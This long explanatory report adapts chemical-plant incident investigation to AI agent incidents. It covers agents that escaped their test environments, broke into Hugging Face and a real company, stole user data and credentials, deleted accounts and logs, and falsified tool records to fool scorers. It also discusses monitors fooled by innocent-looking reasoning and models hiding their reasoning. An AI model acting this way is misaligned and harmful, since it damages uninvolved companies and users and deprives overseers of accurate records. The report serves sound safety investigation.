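| Cases | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Tests at Irregular for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and probably Google | AISI's cyber ranges |
| Internet access the testers intended | No direct access, only an internal package server | None | Open access |
| How agents reached real systems | They exploited a flaw in the package server | They used a connection that a misconfiguration had left available | They used the access that AISI had given them |
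| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the victim | In Anthropic's case, the company itself, in a review days to months later | AISI, through general security monitoring |
| Where an investigation should start | How did agents defeat the control? | Why did nobody check that the control was there? | Why did the testers still consider the access acceptable? |

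## How do chemical companies investigate an incident?

Chemical companies use much the same procedure whether a safeguard failed or nobody had installed one. The standard guide is *Guidelines for Investigating Process Safety Incidents, Third Edition* (2019), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety. It covers the process from classifying an incident and choosing a team to carrying out recommendations and communicating the findings. AIChE says the methods also work for other events, such as quality and reliability failures. HSE's workbook, which suits smaller businesses, has only four steps: gather information, analyse it, identify ways to control the risk, and carry out an action plan.

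An explosion at a BP refinery in 2005 illustrates the procedure well because several inquiries examined it, some in more depth than others.

### The accident at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes a component of petrol. As they filled a tall distillation tower with liquid hydrocarbons, the level rose far too high. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

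The tower overflowed and its pressure relief valves opened. Flammable liquid ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges. The drum's stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn off what came out. Liquid shot from the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited at about 1:20 p.m.

The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. The CSB reported in its preliminary findings (2005) that all the deaths occurred in or around work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the release.

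### Deciding what to investigate

In the United States, OSHA's process safety management rule sets the legal minimum. It covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Employers must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release in the workplace or "could reasonably have resulted in" one, even if nobody was hurt.

HSE's workbook bases the scale of an investigation on the worst harm the event could have caused and the chance of a repeat, rather than on the actual injury. A supervisor can investigate a minor event alone, but an event that could have killed someone requires a team under senior management. By that standard, the AISI agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project would require a full investigation even though it did no lasting harm.

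Both approaches depend on someone recognising a near miss. The tower at Texas City had overfilled before, and the CSB's report also lists earlier incidents involving the refinery's blowdown systems. An overfill could easily have looked like a routine upset to staff who had seen a unit recover each time.

OSHA requires the investigation to begin as promptly as possible, and no later than 48 hours after the incident. That limit makes sense for explosions, which people notice immediately, but it would do little for AI testing, where incidents such as Anthropic's in January can go unnoticed for months. A similar rule for labs would have to count from discovery. It would also have to require labs to search for incidents, because otherwise the deadline would never apply to a lab that didn't read its transcripts.

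### Choosing a team

The OSHA rule requires a team with at least one person who knows the process and others with the knowledge and experience to investigate thoroughly. If the incident involved a contractor's work, the team must include one of the contractor's employees. According to BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), BP set up its team immediately after the explosion and gathered evidence jointly with three contractors.

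The rule also says employers must give investigators the information they need, even if it includes trade secrets. Employers can ask investigators to sign confidentiality agreements.

AI labs could adopt both provisions with little change. A team investigating Anthropic's incidents without anyone from Irregular would lack the people who knew the test environments best. Irregular's customers also compete with one another, so each has reason to keep the details of its models and tests confidential.

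OSHA's investigation clause does not require a team member from outside the companies involved. A plant can therefore meet the legal minimum with a team made up entirely of people whose decisions, or whose managers' decisions, may have contributed to the accident.

### Gathering evidence and building a timeline

The Center's guidelines put preserving the scene before collecting evidence and interviewing witnesses. The order matters because cleaning up or restarting a plant can destroy evidence. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that even surviving evidence can be hard to identify and analyse.

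At Texas City, CSB investigators used the pattern of blast damage to work out where the explosion began, according to *BP Texas City*, a paper that AIChE published. They also reviewed the equipment's design, the maintenance procedures and the plant's past accidents. They tested instruments and found corrosion and a hole in the float of the blowdown drum's high-level alarm. They simulated the spread of the vapour cloud and compared the result with what they observed on the ground. The CSB interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

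Investigators then put events in order. The CSB built one timeline from the unit's shutdown to the explosion, and another that started in the 1950s. A short timeline helps establish which equipment failed and what people did about it. The longer one can reveal decisions that nobody working that day took part in, such as the original choice of a stack without a flare.

Investigators also discard explanations at this stage. The CSB considered whether distraction had contributed to the accident and concluded that it had not. Investigators can leave some questions open and continue with the rest. According to the AIChE paper, the exact ignition source remained unknown because several things on the ground could have ignited the vapour, including idling vehicles. A refinery has many possible ignition sources, so it was more useful to learn why such a large cloud had formed.

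### From the overfilled tower to management

BP's investigators identified four causal factors, which they called "critical factors", without which the accident would not have happened, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). They concerned the loss of containment, the way staff ran the start-up, the placement of trailers near the unit and the design of the blowdown stack.

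Investigators get from causal factors to root causes by asking why each factor existed, then asking why about each answer. They often draw the results as a diagram, and the CSB's report includes one.

The operators of the overfilled tower did not realise how full it was, partly because the level reading was wrong. The control room screen made the overfilling harder to notice because it showed product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in. The CSB found that weaknesses in maintenance procedures, training and the way the refinery managed known defects contributed to the instrument faults.

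The CSB also found that fatigue had impaired the operators' performance, that too few people were on duty for a start-up and that the operators' training was inadequate. BP had no policy for preventing fatigue. The CSB traced the staffing and training problems to decisions by refinery and corporate managers, and it examined budget cuts in 1999, 2000 and 2005.

BP's senior managers judged safety at Texas City largely by its rate of personal injuries, which mostly reflects everyday accidents such as falls. That rate can improve while the equipment that prevents explosions gets worse. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), the CSB found that attention to injury rates had obscured serious deficiencies in process safety.

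The CSB traced attempts to remove blowdown drums and stacks of this kind from the refinery back to 1991, and OSHA had issued a citation over them in 1992. An investigator who stopped at the operators' mistakes would have missed this history, and the next overfilled tower would have discharged through the same kind of stack.

### Recommendations and follow-up

Under the OSHA rule, the final report must give the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, a description of what happened, the factors that contributed and any recommendations. The two dates make a late start easy to spot.

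The employer must then have a system for resolving the recommendations promptly, and must document what it does about them. It must also review the report with all workers whose jobs the findings affect, including contractors' employees, and keep it for five years.

Recommendations need to go to someone with the power to act on them, who may not be at the plant. The CSB addressed its final recommendations to BP's board, the refinery, OSHA, the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute, which writes industry standards. It also made recommendations to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, whose guidance on investigations the industry uses.

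The CSB issued recommendations on trailers, blowdown drums and BP's safety culture before it published its final report. AI labs could likewise warn others immediately about a hazard, such as an unexpected internet connection, and leave their conclusions about its causes until later. Anthropic's July account gave the warning and the conclusions together.

Five years is a short time to keep incident reports, because old reports are useful for spotting patterns. A refinery could lawfully have thrown away a report on a near miss from January 2000 before the tower overflowed in March 2005. The Center's definition of incident investigation, which the OECD quotes in its guiding principles on chemical accidents, includes tracking incident data over time to find recurring events.

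### The legal duty to find root causes

OSHA's investigation clause requires only "the factors that contributed to the incident" and does not mention root causes, so a company could probably satisfy it by reporting that operators had overfilled a tower and recommending more training. Under the OECD's stricter principles, investigators should look beyond the immediate or apparent causes.

The EPA's parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, is meant to protect the public as well as workers. It repeats most of OSHA's wording but is stricter about accidents serious enough to go into a site's official accident history. The report on such an accident must cover the initiating event, the direct and indirect contributing factors and the root causes. The company must find the root causes using "a recognized method" and finish within 12 months, unless the regulator agrees to an extension.

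Near misses do not trigger this extra duty, but companies must still investigate them. The version for higher-hazard processes explicitly covers near misses. It also makes clear that a company must investigate even if the accident destroyed the process or the company has since shut it down. Without a similar rule, an AI lab that deletes the test environment after an incident might consider the matter closed.

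Companies do not yet have to comply with the root-cause requirement. The EPA introduced it in a 2017 rule, but most of that rule never took effect, according to the agency's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The EPA rescinded the requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2024, with a compliance deadline of 10 May 2027.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule, including by narrowing the requirement for outside audits. But *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA's proposal, keeps the root-cause provision and its deadline. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final version late in the year, but the EPA had not issued one by early December. If the deadline holds, the root-cause requirement will apply ten years after the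 EPA first adopted it.

### Three inquiries into Texas City

BP published its interim findings on 17 May 2005, 55 days after the explosion. Its team concluded that failures by personnel before and during the start-up had led to the accident, as Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005) reported. In its final report that December, BP still held that its staff's failure to follow procedures was a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP: Final Report Confirms that Personnel Failures Sparked Texas City Tragedy* (2005). But the final report also identified what BP called system causes.

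The second inquiry examined safety culture and oversight at BP's five US refineries, not the cause of the explosion. At the CSB's urging, BP gave the job to an independent panel of 11 people led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded in January 2007 that BP had not made process safety a core value across all five refineries. One of its ten recommendations was that BP's board should closely monitor safety at its facilities.

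The CSB's inquiry took nearly two years. In March 2007 its members voted 5–0 to approve a final report that described a "broken safety culture" (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). The CSB attributed the disaster to organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP.

It also criticised OSHA for failing to enforce the process safety rule at refineries. OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, according to EHS Today, and so relied on the same kind of measure that had misled BP.

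| | BP's internal team | Baker panel | CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | BP executives and specialists, among others | 11 independent members | Federal investigators |
| Main question | What caused the explosion? | How well did BP manage process safety at its US refineries? | What caused the explosion, and what part did management and regulators play? |
| Final report | December 2005 | January 2007 | March 2007 |
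| Main finding | Staff did not follow procedures, and there were system causes behind the accident | BP had not made process safety a core value | Deficiencies at all levels of BP, and weak enforcement by OSHA |
| Who received recommendations | BP | BP | BP, OSHA, the steelworkers' union and industry bodies |

The findings are mostly compatible. BP was right that staff had departed from the written procedures. The CSB asked why, and found that the procedures did not match how people worked and that the working environment encouraged departures from them. BP's finding might reasonably lead to retraining the operators, but that would do little good if the procedures were still unrealistic.

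The choice of investigator also limited what each inquiry could find. BP's team reported to the executives it would have had to criticise. The Baker panel was free to criticise them, but its remit did not cover the causes of the explosion. Only the CSB was in a position to investigate how a government agency, as well as BP, had contributed to the explosion.

A broader inquiry can also take longer, and the CSB's took nearly twice as long as the EPA's rule would allow a company. The CSB's broadest conclusions are harder to test than its technical ones. Investigators can inspect a corroded float, but no experiment can establish that a different board would have prevented the explosion. Hindsight makes this worse, because after an accident almost any large company will have an old memo that looks like a warning.

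The CSB's most convincing evidence against BP's management dates from before the explosion. A 2002 study warned of a possible major accident at the site, and a key risk listed for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". ICIS notes that 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, about one every 16 months.

### How well the procedure works in practice

Those earlier deaths and releases gave the refinery many chances to learn. OSHA's rule already required it to investigate serious incidents and near misses, but a chapter of the CSB's report describes deficiencies in how it did so. OSHA also requires companies to audit their compliance at least every three years. Texas City had process safety audits in 2001 and 2004, but the tower still overflowed in 2005. The CSB criticised a "check the box" attitude at BP, in which people completed safety paperwork without controlling the hazards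 it described.

The Texas City refinery explosion shows that a large company can have a legal duty to investigate, an audit programme and trained safety staff, and still fail to learn from repeated warnings. One refinery that exploded is a poor sample of the industry, though. Plants that investigate their near misses well may never face a federal inquiry, so their successes are harder to see.

Stricter reporting requirements can make investigations less candid. The 2024 EPA rule required companies to report some of the safety recommendations they had rejected, along with their reasons. The EPA later proposed dropping this requirement, arguing that teams might stop recording ideas as recommendations to avoid justifying their rejection. The requirement covered hazard reviews rather than accident investigations, and the EPA presented the effect as a possibility, without measurements. But the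 same incentive would exist at an AI lab that had to publish every recommendation it rejected.

Even a thorough public report may not prevent a similar accident. In 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the agency's report on the Toledo fire cited Texas City as one of several accidents that investigators had already examined in public. The Toledo refinery was also one of the five that the Baker panel had studied.

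## What evidence should be saved, and can it be trusted?

Investigators at Texas City had damaged equipment to examine, but an agent incident leaves little except data, which an ordinary repair can erase. On 6 July, while dealing with the flaw that had let agents take over its package server, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server. According to METR, the switch erased every message agents had left on the old one. METR later saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. If OpenAI had copied the old server's storage first, investigators could have read the messages, and the repair would probably not have taken much longer.

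### What to save

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups and match each to the records that could reveal it. System factors are faults in how the developer trained or built the agent. Contextual factors lie in the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

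Many records help with only one group. A user's prompt is evidence about the context, and a developer's log of model changes is evidence about the system. The agent's actions and written reasoning can provide evidence about all three groups. In the clinic example, the prompt would show whether the lab had described the patients as fictional, but only the transcript could show whether the agent noticed a suspicious address and continued anyway.

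Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, even if a public report contains only redacted extracts. Developers would keep these records for a default period, or longer if someone opens an investigation or the use is risky. In 2025, Anthropic's default retention period for customers' data was 30 days. If the same limit had applied to its tests, the transcript of the January incident would have been deleted months before anyone looked for it.

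The list concentrates on the agent and its tools. It has no entry for staff decisions, although the aviation scheme it draws on includes the organisation's practices. An investigator of a test incident also needs records of those decisions and the code that scored the test.

| Record | What it can establish | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | What the testers told the agent and what limits they set | Anthropic told its agents they were offline but did not list permitted targets |
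| Transcript with full reasoning | What the agent did and saw, and the reasons it gave | Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company |
| Exact time of each action | The order of events, and how they match other organisations' logs | Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after the leak |
| The exact model version | Whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun | Anthropic's research model usually continued the attack it had once stopped |
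| Network and identity logs | Which systems the agent reached, and with whose credentials | Unusual data transfers alerted AISI |
| Contents of shared tools | What agents left for one another | OpenAI's agents stored messages on the package server |
| Scorer code | What the agent could really gain by an action | OpenAI's agents feared a check of their transcripts that did not exist |
| Training records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of biased reasoning |
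| Staff decisions | Who approved the test and what they knew | OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July |

Outside testers may be unable to save some of this evidence themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that several Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A contractor using the ordinary customer interface might therefore never receive the full transcript. The lab has to save it, and the contract should probably require this.

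### What METR could not see

During its first two visits to OpenAI, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcript set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

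OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple keyword search for runs that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. This brought METR's total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. It linked six more to an agent but not to an action, and found no author for the last one. Some of the missing actions came after a transcript broke off, and others were in sections lost when an agent's sandbox restarted.

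METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports the first figure only roughly, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

The check would also miss an agent that joined the attack without using the board, because the keyword and the sampled messages both came from there. METR thinks the agents' other channels held only a small minority of the relevant messages.

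A stronger check would start from a list produced by a different system. The software that launches runs counts how many it starts, so a lab can compare that number with the number of complete transcripts. The lab can also sample outgoing network connections and try to match each one to a run's transcript. Any connection without a match points to missing evidence.

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when the time happened to appear in what an agent saw, for example in a web server's reply, and assumed that the actions in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of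 the estimates were within five minutes.

That test favoured passages with many clock readings, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Such errors matter when investigators want to know which agents influenced others. Three agents seemed to have discovered one technique before the agent that spread it, but METR could not rule out that its reconstructed times were wrong. Recording the time of each action during the run would have avoided this uncertainty.

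METR also had no access to the research model behind most of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented METR from questioning the model or restarting it from a point in a transcript. Anthropic did both with the research model in its own incident. A lab could contain a model and still let investigators study it by keeping a locked copy for them to run on an isolated machine.

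### Altered records

In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents made the record of their tool use differ from what had happened. METR describes all the cases it saw as tests that were easy to notice. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

The count is a minimum, because the search that found the 96 missed at least one agent that METR knew had done the same thing. METR's first search for deception had not picked up any of these alterations. A subtler alteration would be harder to find. METR argues that if agents had managed to hide large changes, it would also have seen some attempts of middling quality, and it saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search being able to recognise such attempts.

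Agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own sandboxes. This did not affect METR's transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Labs should therefore send logs, as the agent works, to storage that neither the agent nor any account it could take over can change. OpenAI copied the message board for investigators on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems running it. METR thinks agents probably did not alter the board in any important way but could not rule it out.

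Secure storage prevents later editing, but it can't correct a record that was false when it was saved. To detect a false record, investigators need a second one from a source the agent does not control, such as a network monitor or the target's own logs. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the network log shows a large transfer at the same moment, the investigator knows which part of the transcript to examine.

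### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process), and METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI. The team gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for the team to check fully.

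The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Bias was harder to spot than error. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

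Sol had also powered some of the attacking agents, so METR was partly relying on a model involved in the attacks to read the evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between a monitor and the model it watches as a type of failure. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Investigators could reduce this risk by giving some of the same transcripts to another developer's model and having a person settle the disagreements. But two models can miss the same things, so this would not replace human reading.

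METR thinks that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have covered so much material in the time available. Reviewers therefore have to choose which parts to read. METR's staff mostly read passages that the analysis agents had picked out, along with some random ones. Reviewers can confirm that something happened by reading the selected passages, but they need a random sample to find what the agents left out.

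If people read 60 randomly chosen transcripts that an AI reader had cleared and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the AI missed something in fewer than 5% of the transcripts it cleared. If the transcripts are long, they can sample passages instead, but the result then applies only to passages, not to whole transcripts.

Reading transcripts at random does not work for very rare events. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500, people would have to read some 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a single incident. It is better to test the AI reader on known cases. In a study of cheating in its evaluations, AISI ran its AI monitor on examples people had already identified to estimate how many it missed, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

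### The transcripts Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic's July review also relied on AI agents, partly because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agents had to find the transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. They missed an entire set, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. When Anthropic scanned that set, it found the fourth incident.

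The search had never reached those transcripts, so reading more carefully would not have prevented this mistake. Anthropic might have prevented it by starting with a list of every run in Irregular's environments and checking off each transcript, which should have made the missing set stand out. Preparing evidence for METR, an outside investigator, seems to have had a similar effect before METR had examined any of it.

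In Anthropic's later, wider search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and all of them came from the same contractor's environments. The search could still miss incidents that look different.

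### Is written reasoning evidence of motive?

An agent's written reasoning can help an AI reader or mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the monitor had accepted this. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into the same general weakness.

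Removing the reasoning can hide evidence. In the run where Anthropic's research model broke into a company's application, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Investigators can instead have one reader judge the actions alone and another read the full transcript. If the two disagree, the reasoning may contain an excuse or an admission.

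Researchers regard written reasoning as useful but fragile evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it alongside other methods and warned that developers' choices could make it less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

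A model's written reasoning deserves some weight partly because models have been poor at controlling it. OpenAI found that models struggled to shape their reasoning on request, even when told that someone was monitoring them. They became worse at it when they reasoned for longer or had more training after the initial stage. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards success, can make models better at controlling their reasoning. An investigator should therefore be wary of assuming that a reassuring result for one model applies to another.

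Newer models also need to write less down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

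If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything, a transcript that shows no bad intention does little to prove the model had none. Long agent runs are better evidence because the agent has more occasions to reveal a plan, but it could still take a short, decisive step without explaining it.

An agent's written reasoning is probably better evidence when it admits a violation than when it excuses one. METR found that many agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and it found no evidence that they had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. Those passages are fairly good evidence that the agents could recognise the limit they were crossing. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation deserves less trust because it justified continuing. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79%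 of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in about 1% of its actions.

A model's account of an incident can change with how it is questioned, as a human witness's can. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 first said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The second answer was correct, but it does not show what the model had assumed during the attack, because the question may have prompted it to reconsider.

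Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both methods still depend on the model describing itself honestly and accurately. Reruns with altered evidence don't depend on this, although they have their own uncertainties. An investigator should therefore report that an agent "wrote that the target was simulated", and should claim that the agent believed this only if its behaviour supports the claim. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check the company's interpretation of the model's words.

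## How do investigators trace an event back to its causes?

A complete transcript records everything an agent did, most of which has nothing to do with the incident. Investigators use charts, trees and checklists to work out which events and conditions contributed to it. In *Comparison of some selected methods for accident investigation*, Sklet (2004) described fourteen methods and recommended combining several in a complex case.

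The most damaging incident at Irregular, in which agents powered by Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, is a good case for trying these methods. Anthropic and Irregular have both published accounts of it, and Anthropic has rerun parts of it with the details changed.

### Sequence charts

A sequence chart shows the main events from left to right in chronological order, with secondary events on a line above. Investigators write each event as one noun and one active verb, such as "agent deletes account", which makes it hard to leave out who did what. Conditions, such as an open connection, go above or below the events they affected. Investigators then ask why each event happened, how each condition arose and why the system allowed it.

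Anthropic published a timeline of the Opus 4.7 run that it studied most closely, which lasted 2,074 actions. Turned on its side, the chart would look like this:

| Actions | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1807 | Agent attacks its assigned target and fails to find the flag | The prompt says there is no internet access and sets no limits on where to look |
| 1816–1838 | Agent finds a real company with almost the same name and attacks it | The internet connection is open, and the company's website lacks common protections |
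| 1841–1861 | Agent downloads all users' email addresses | The agent has already written that the website is real |
| 1870–1892 | Agent reads user data and finds secrets | Nobody stops the run |
| 1911–1912 | Agent deletes a user account and copies chat histories | Nobody stops the run |
| 1960–1969 | Agent loses access | The website's backend stops responding |

The agent spent about 87% of its actions failing at its assigned task, which someone who read only about the attack would miss. The chart also shows a gap in the causal chain, since Anthropic doesn't explain why the website stopped responding. The agent could have caused that too.

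A single timeline works well for one agent, but when several are involved, investigators can use STEP (Sequential Timed Events Plotting), which gives each actor its own row and uses arrows to link one actor's actions to another's. STEP would suit OpenAI's message board, where investigators need to know which messages an agent had seen before it acted. Even the Opus 4.7 case may need extra rows, because the agent found accounts in the company's system with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

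### Testing whether a factor mattered

A chart puts events in order, but an earlier event did not necessarily cause a later one. Investigators still have to test each candidate cause by asking what would have happened without it, which requires specifying what would have taken its place. For example, the prompt told the agent that it had no internet access. The lab could instead have left that line out, told the agent that it did have access, or told it not to use the internet. Each alternative is a separate test and might give a different result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends the last wording because it gives an instruction instead of making a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.

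Investigators can sometimes test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent with one condition changed, instead of imagining the result. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript and counted how often it acted against the real company. With nothing changed, it did so in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

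A clear prohibition might well have stopped this agent, but more evidence that the company was real probably would not have. An investigator with only the transcript could easily have guessed the opposite.

Investigators can use reruns to estimate how often an agent behaves a certain way, but not to determine what it would have done on the original occasion. For AI incidents, it therefore makes sense to count something as a causal factor if removing it would have made the incident much less likely. The reruns also started partway through the task, when the agent had already spent a long time on it, so they show the effect of a late warning, which may differ from the effect of a better prompt at the start.

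The test can also fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the event. If a sandbox has two open routes to the internet, an agent could still get online with only one of them closed, so an investigator who considered them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

### Why-trees and fault trees

A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce an incident. The incident goes at the top, and the conditions that could produce it go underneath, joined by gates. An AND gate means the incident needs every condition below the gate, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

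Engineers often draw fault trees before an accident, to estimate how likely one is. Suppose that one clinic sandbox in 50 contains real email addresses and one in 100 has open outgoing mail. Strangers receive messages only if both are true, so an AND gate joins the two conditions. If the faults are independent, they coincide in one sandbox in 5,000. If the same careless contractor causes both, they could coincide in as many as one in 100. If mail can also get out by a second route, open in one sandbox in 100, an OR gate joins the two routes. The chance that at least one is open is about 2% if they are independent.

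A why-tree uses the same gates to trace the causes of an event that has happened. An OR gate in a why-tree usually marks a question that investigators haven't settled. At Texas City, for example, an idling vehicle or some other source ignited the vapour, and the tree would keep both possibilities until evidence ruled one out.

The gates also affect what the lab needs to fix. Removing any one condition under an AND gate would have prevented the incident, but under an OR gate the lab has to address every alternative.

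### A why-tree for the Opus 4.7 incident

In the tree below, "established" means the published evidence shows both that the condition existed and that it contributed. "Inferred" means the condition is well documented but its effect is a matter of judgement. "Unknown" means the published evidence can't settle the question.

An agent broke into a real company and took its users' data. This needed all four of the numbered conditions (AND):

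1. The agent could reach the public internet (established), which needed both of these (AND):
   - A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open (established). Either nobody had written down the agreed set-up, or somebody had and others did not follow it (OR, unknown).
   - Nobody checked for a connection before the run (inferred).
2. The agent treated the real company as its target (established), which probably needed the first two of these and perhaps the third (AND):
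   - The company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and Irregular's check had missed it (established).
   - The agent had failed to find the flag at its assigned target (inferred).
   - The prompt told the agent that it had no internet access (unknown).
3. The agent carried on after recognising that the company was real (established), which probably needed both of these (AND):
   - No instruction put other systems off limits (inferred, with support from the reruns).
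   - Nobody was watching who could have stopped the run (inferred).
4. The company's website had weak security (inferred).

The missing check belongs under the open connection because the check mattered only as a chance to find that connection. Listing the two as separate causes would count part of the same failure twice.

The effect of the prompt's false line on this incident remains unknown. Anthropic suggested in July that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they had internet access. That is plausible for Mythos 5, which kept writing that the internet was simulated. But Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real and attacked it anyway. The reruns that Anthropic describes used the same false line, so they do not show what effect it had.

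Irregular says the instructions did give the simulated target's internal addresses. But an agent given those addresses has not been told to stay away from everything else. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name.

The victim company's weak security passes the counterfactual test reasonably well, since better protection might have kept this agent out. It would still be a poor target for corrective action, because the company never agreed to take part in a test and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was responsible for its defences.

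### What changes in the other incidents

Each of Anthropic's other incidents needs its own tree. The matching name is not a cause in any of them, but in two the agent again had no workable task. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abort, found that the command did not work, and tried to give up seven more times.

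Anthropic tested this branch in the research model's case by adding a permitted way to end the task without a penalty. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where its target went down, the model quit within four turns every time. This result makes the lack of a way out one of the best-supported causal factors in the four cases, although no account mentioned it in July.

The AISI case helps check the branch about internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, so Mythos 5 misbehaved there without any misconfiguration. A tree for this whole class of incident would need an OR gate above the misconfiguration, because an agent can have internet access by mistake or by design. Correcting the mistake would close only one of those routes. AISI's runs involved a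 different model, so they don't show what Opus 4.7 would have done with access it knew about.

### How the five whys lose the other branches

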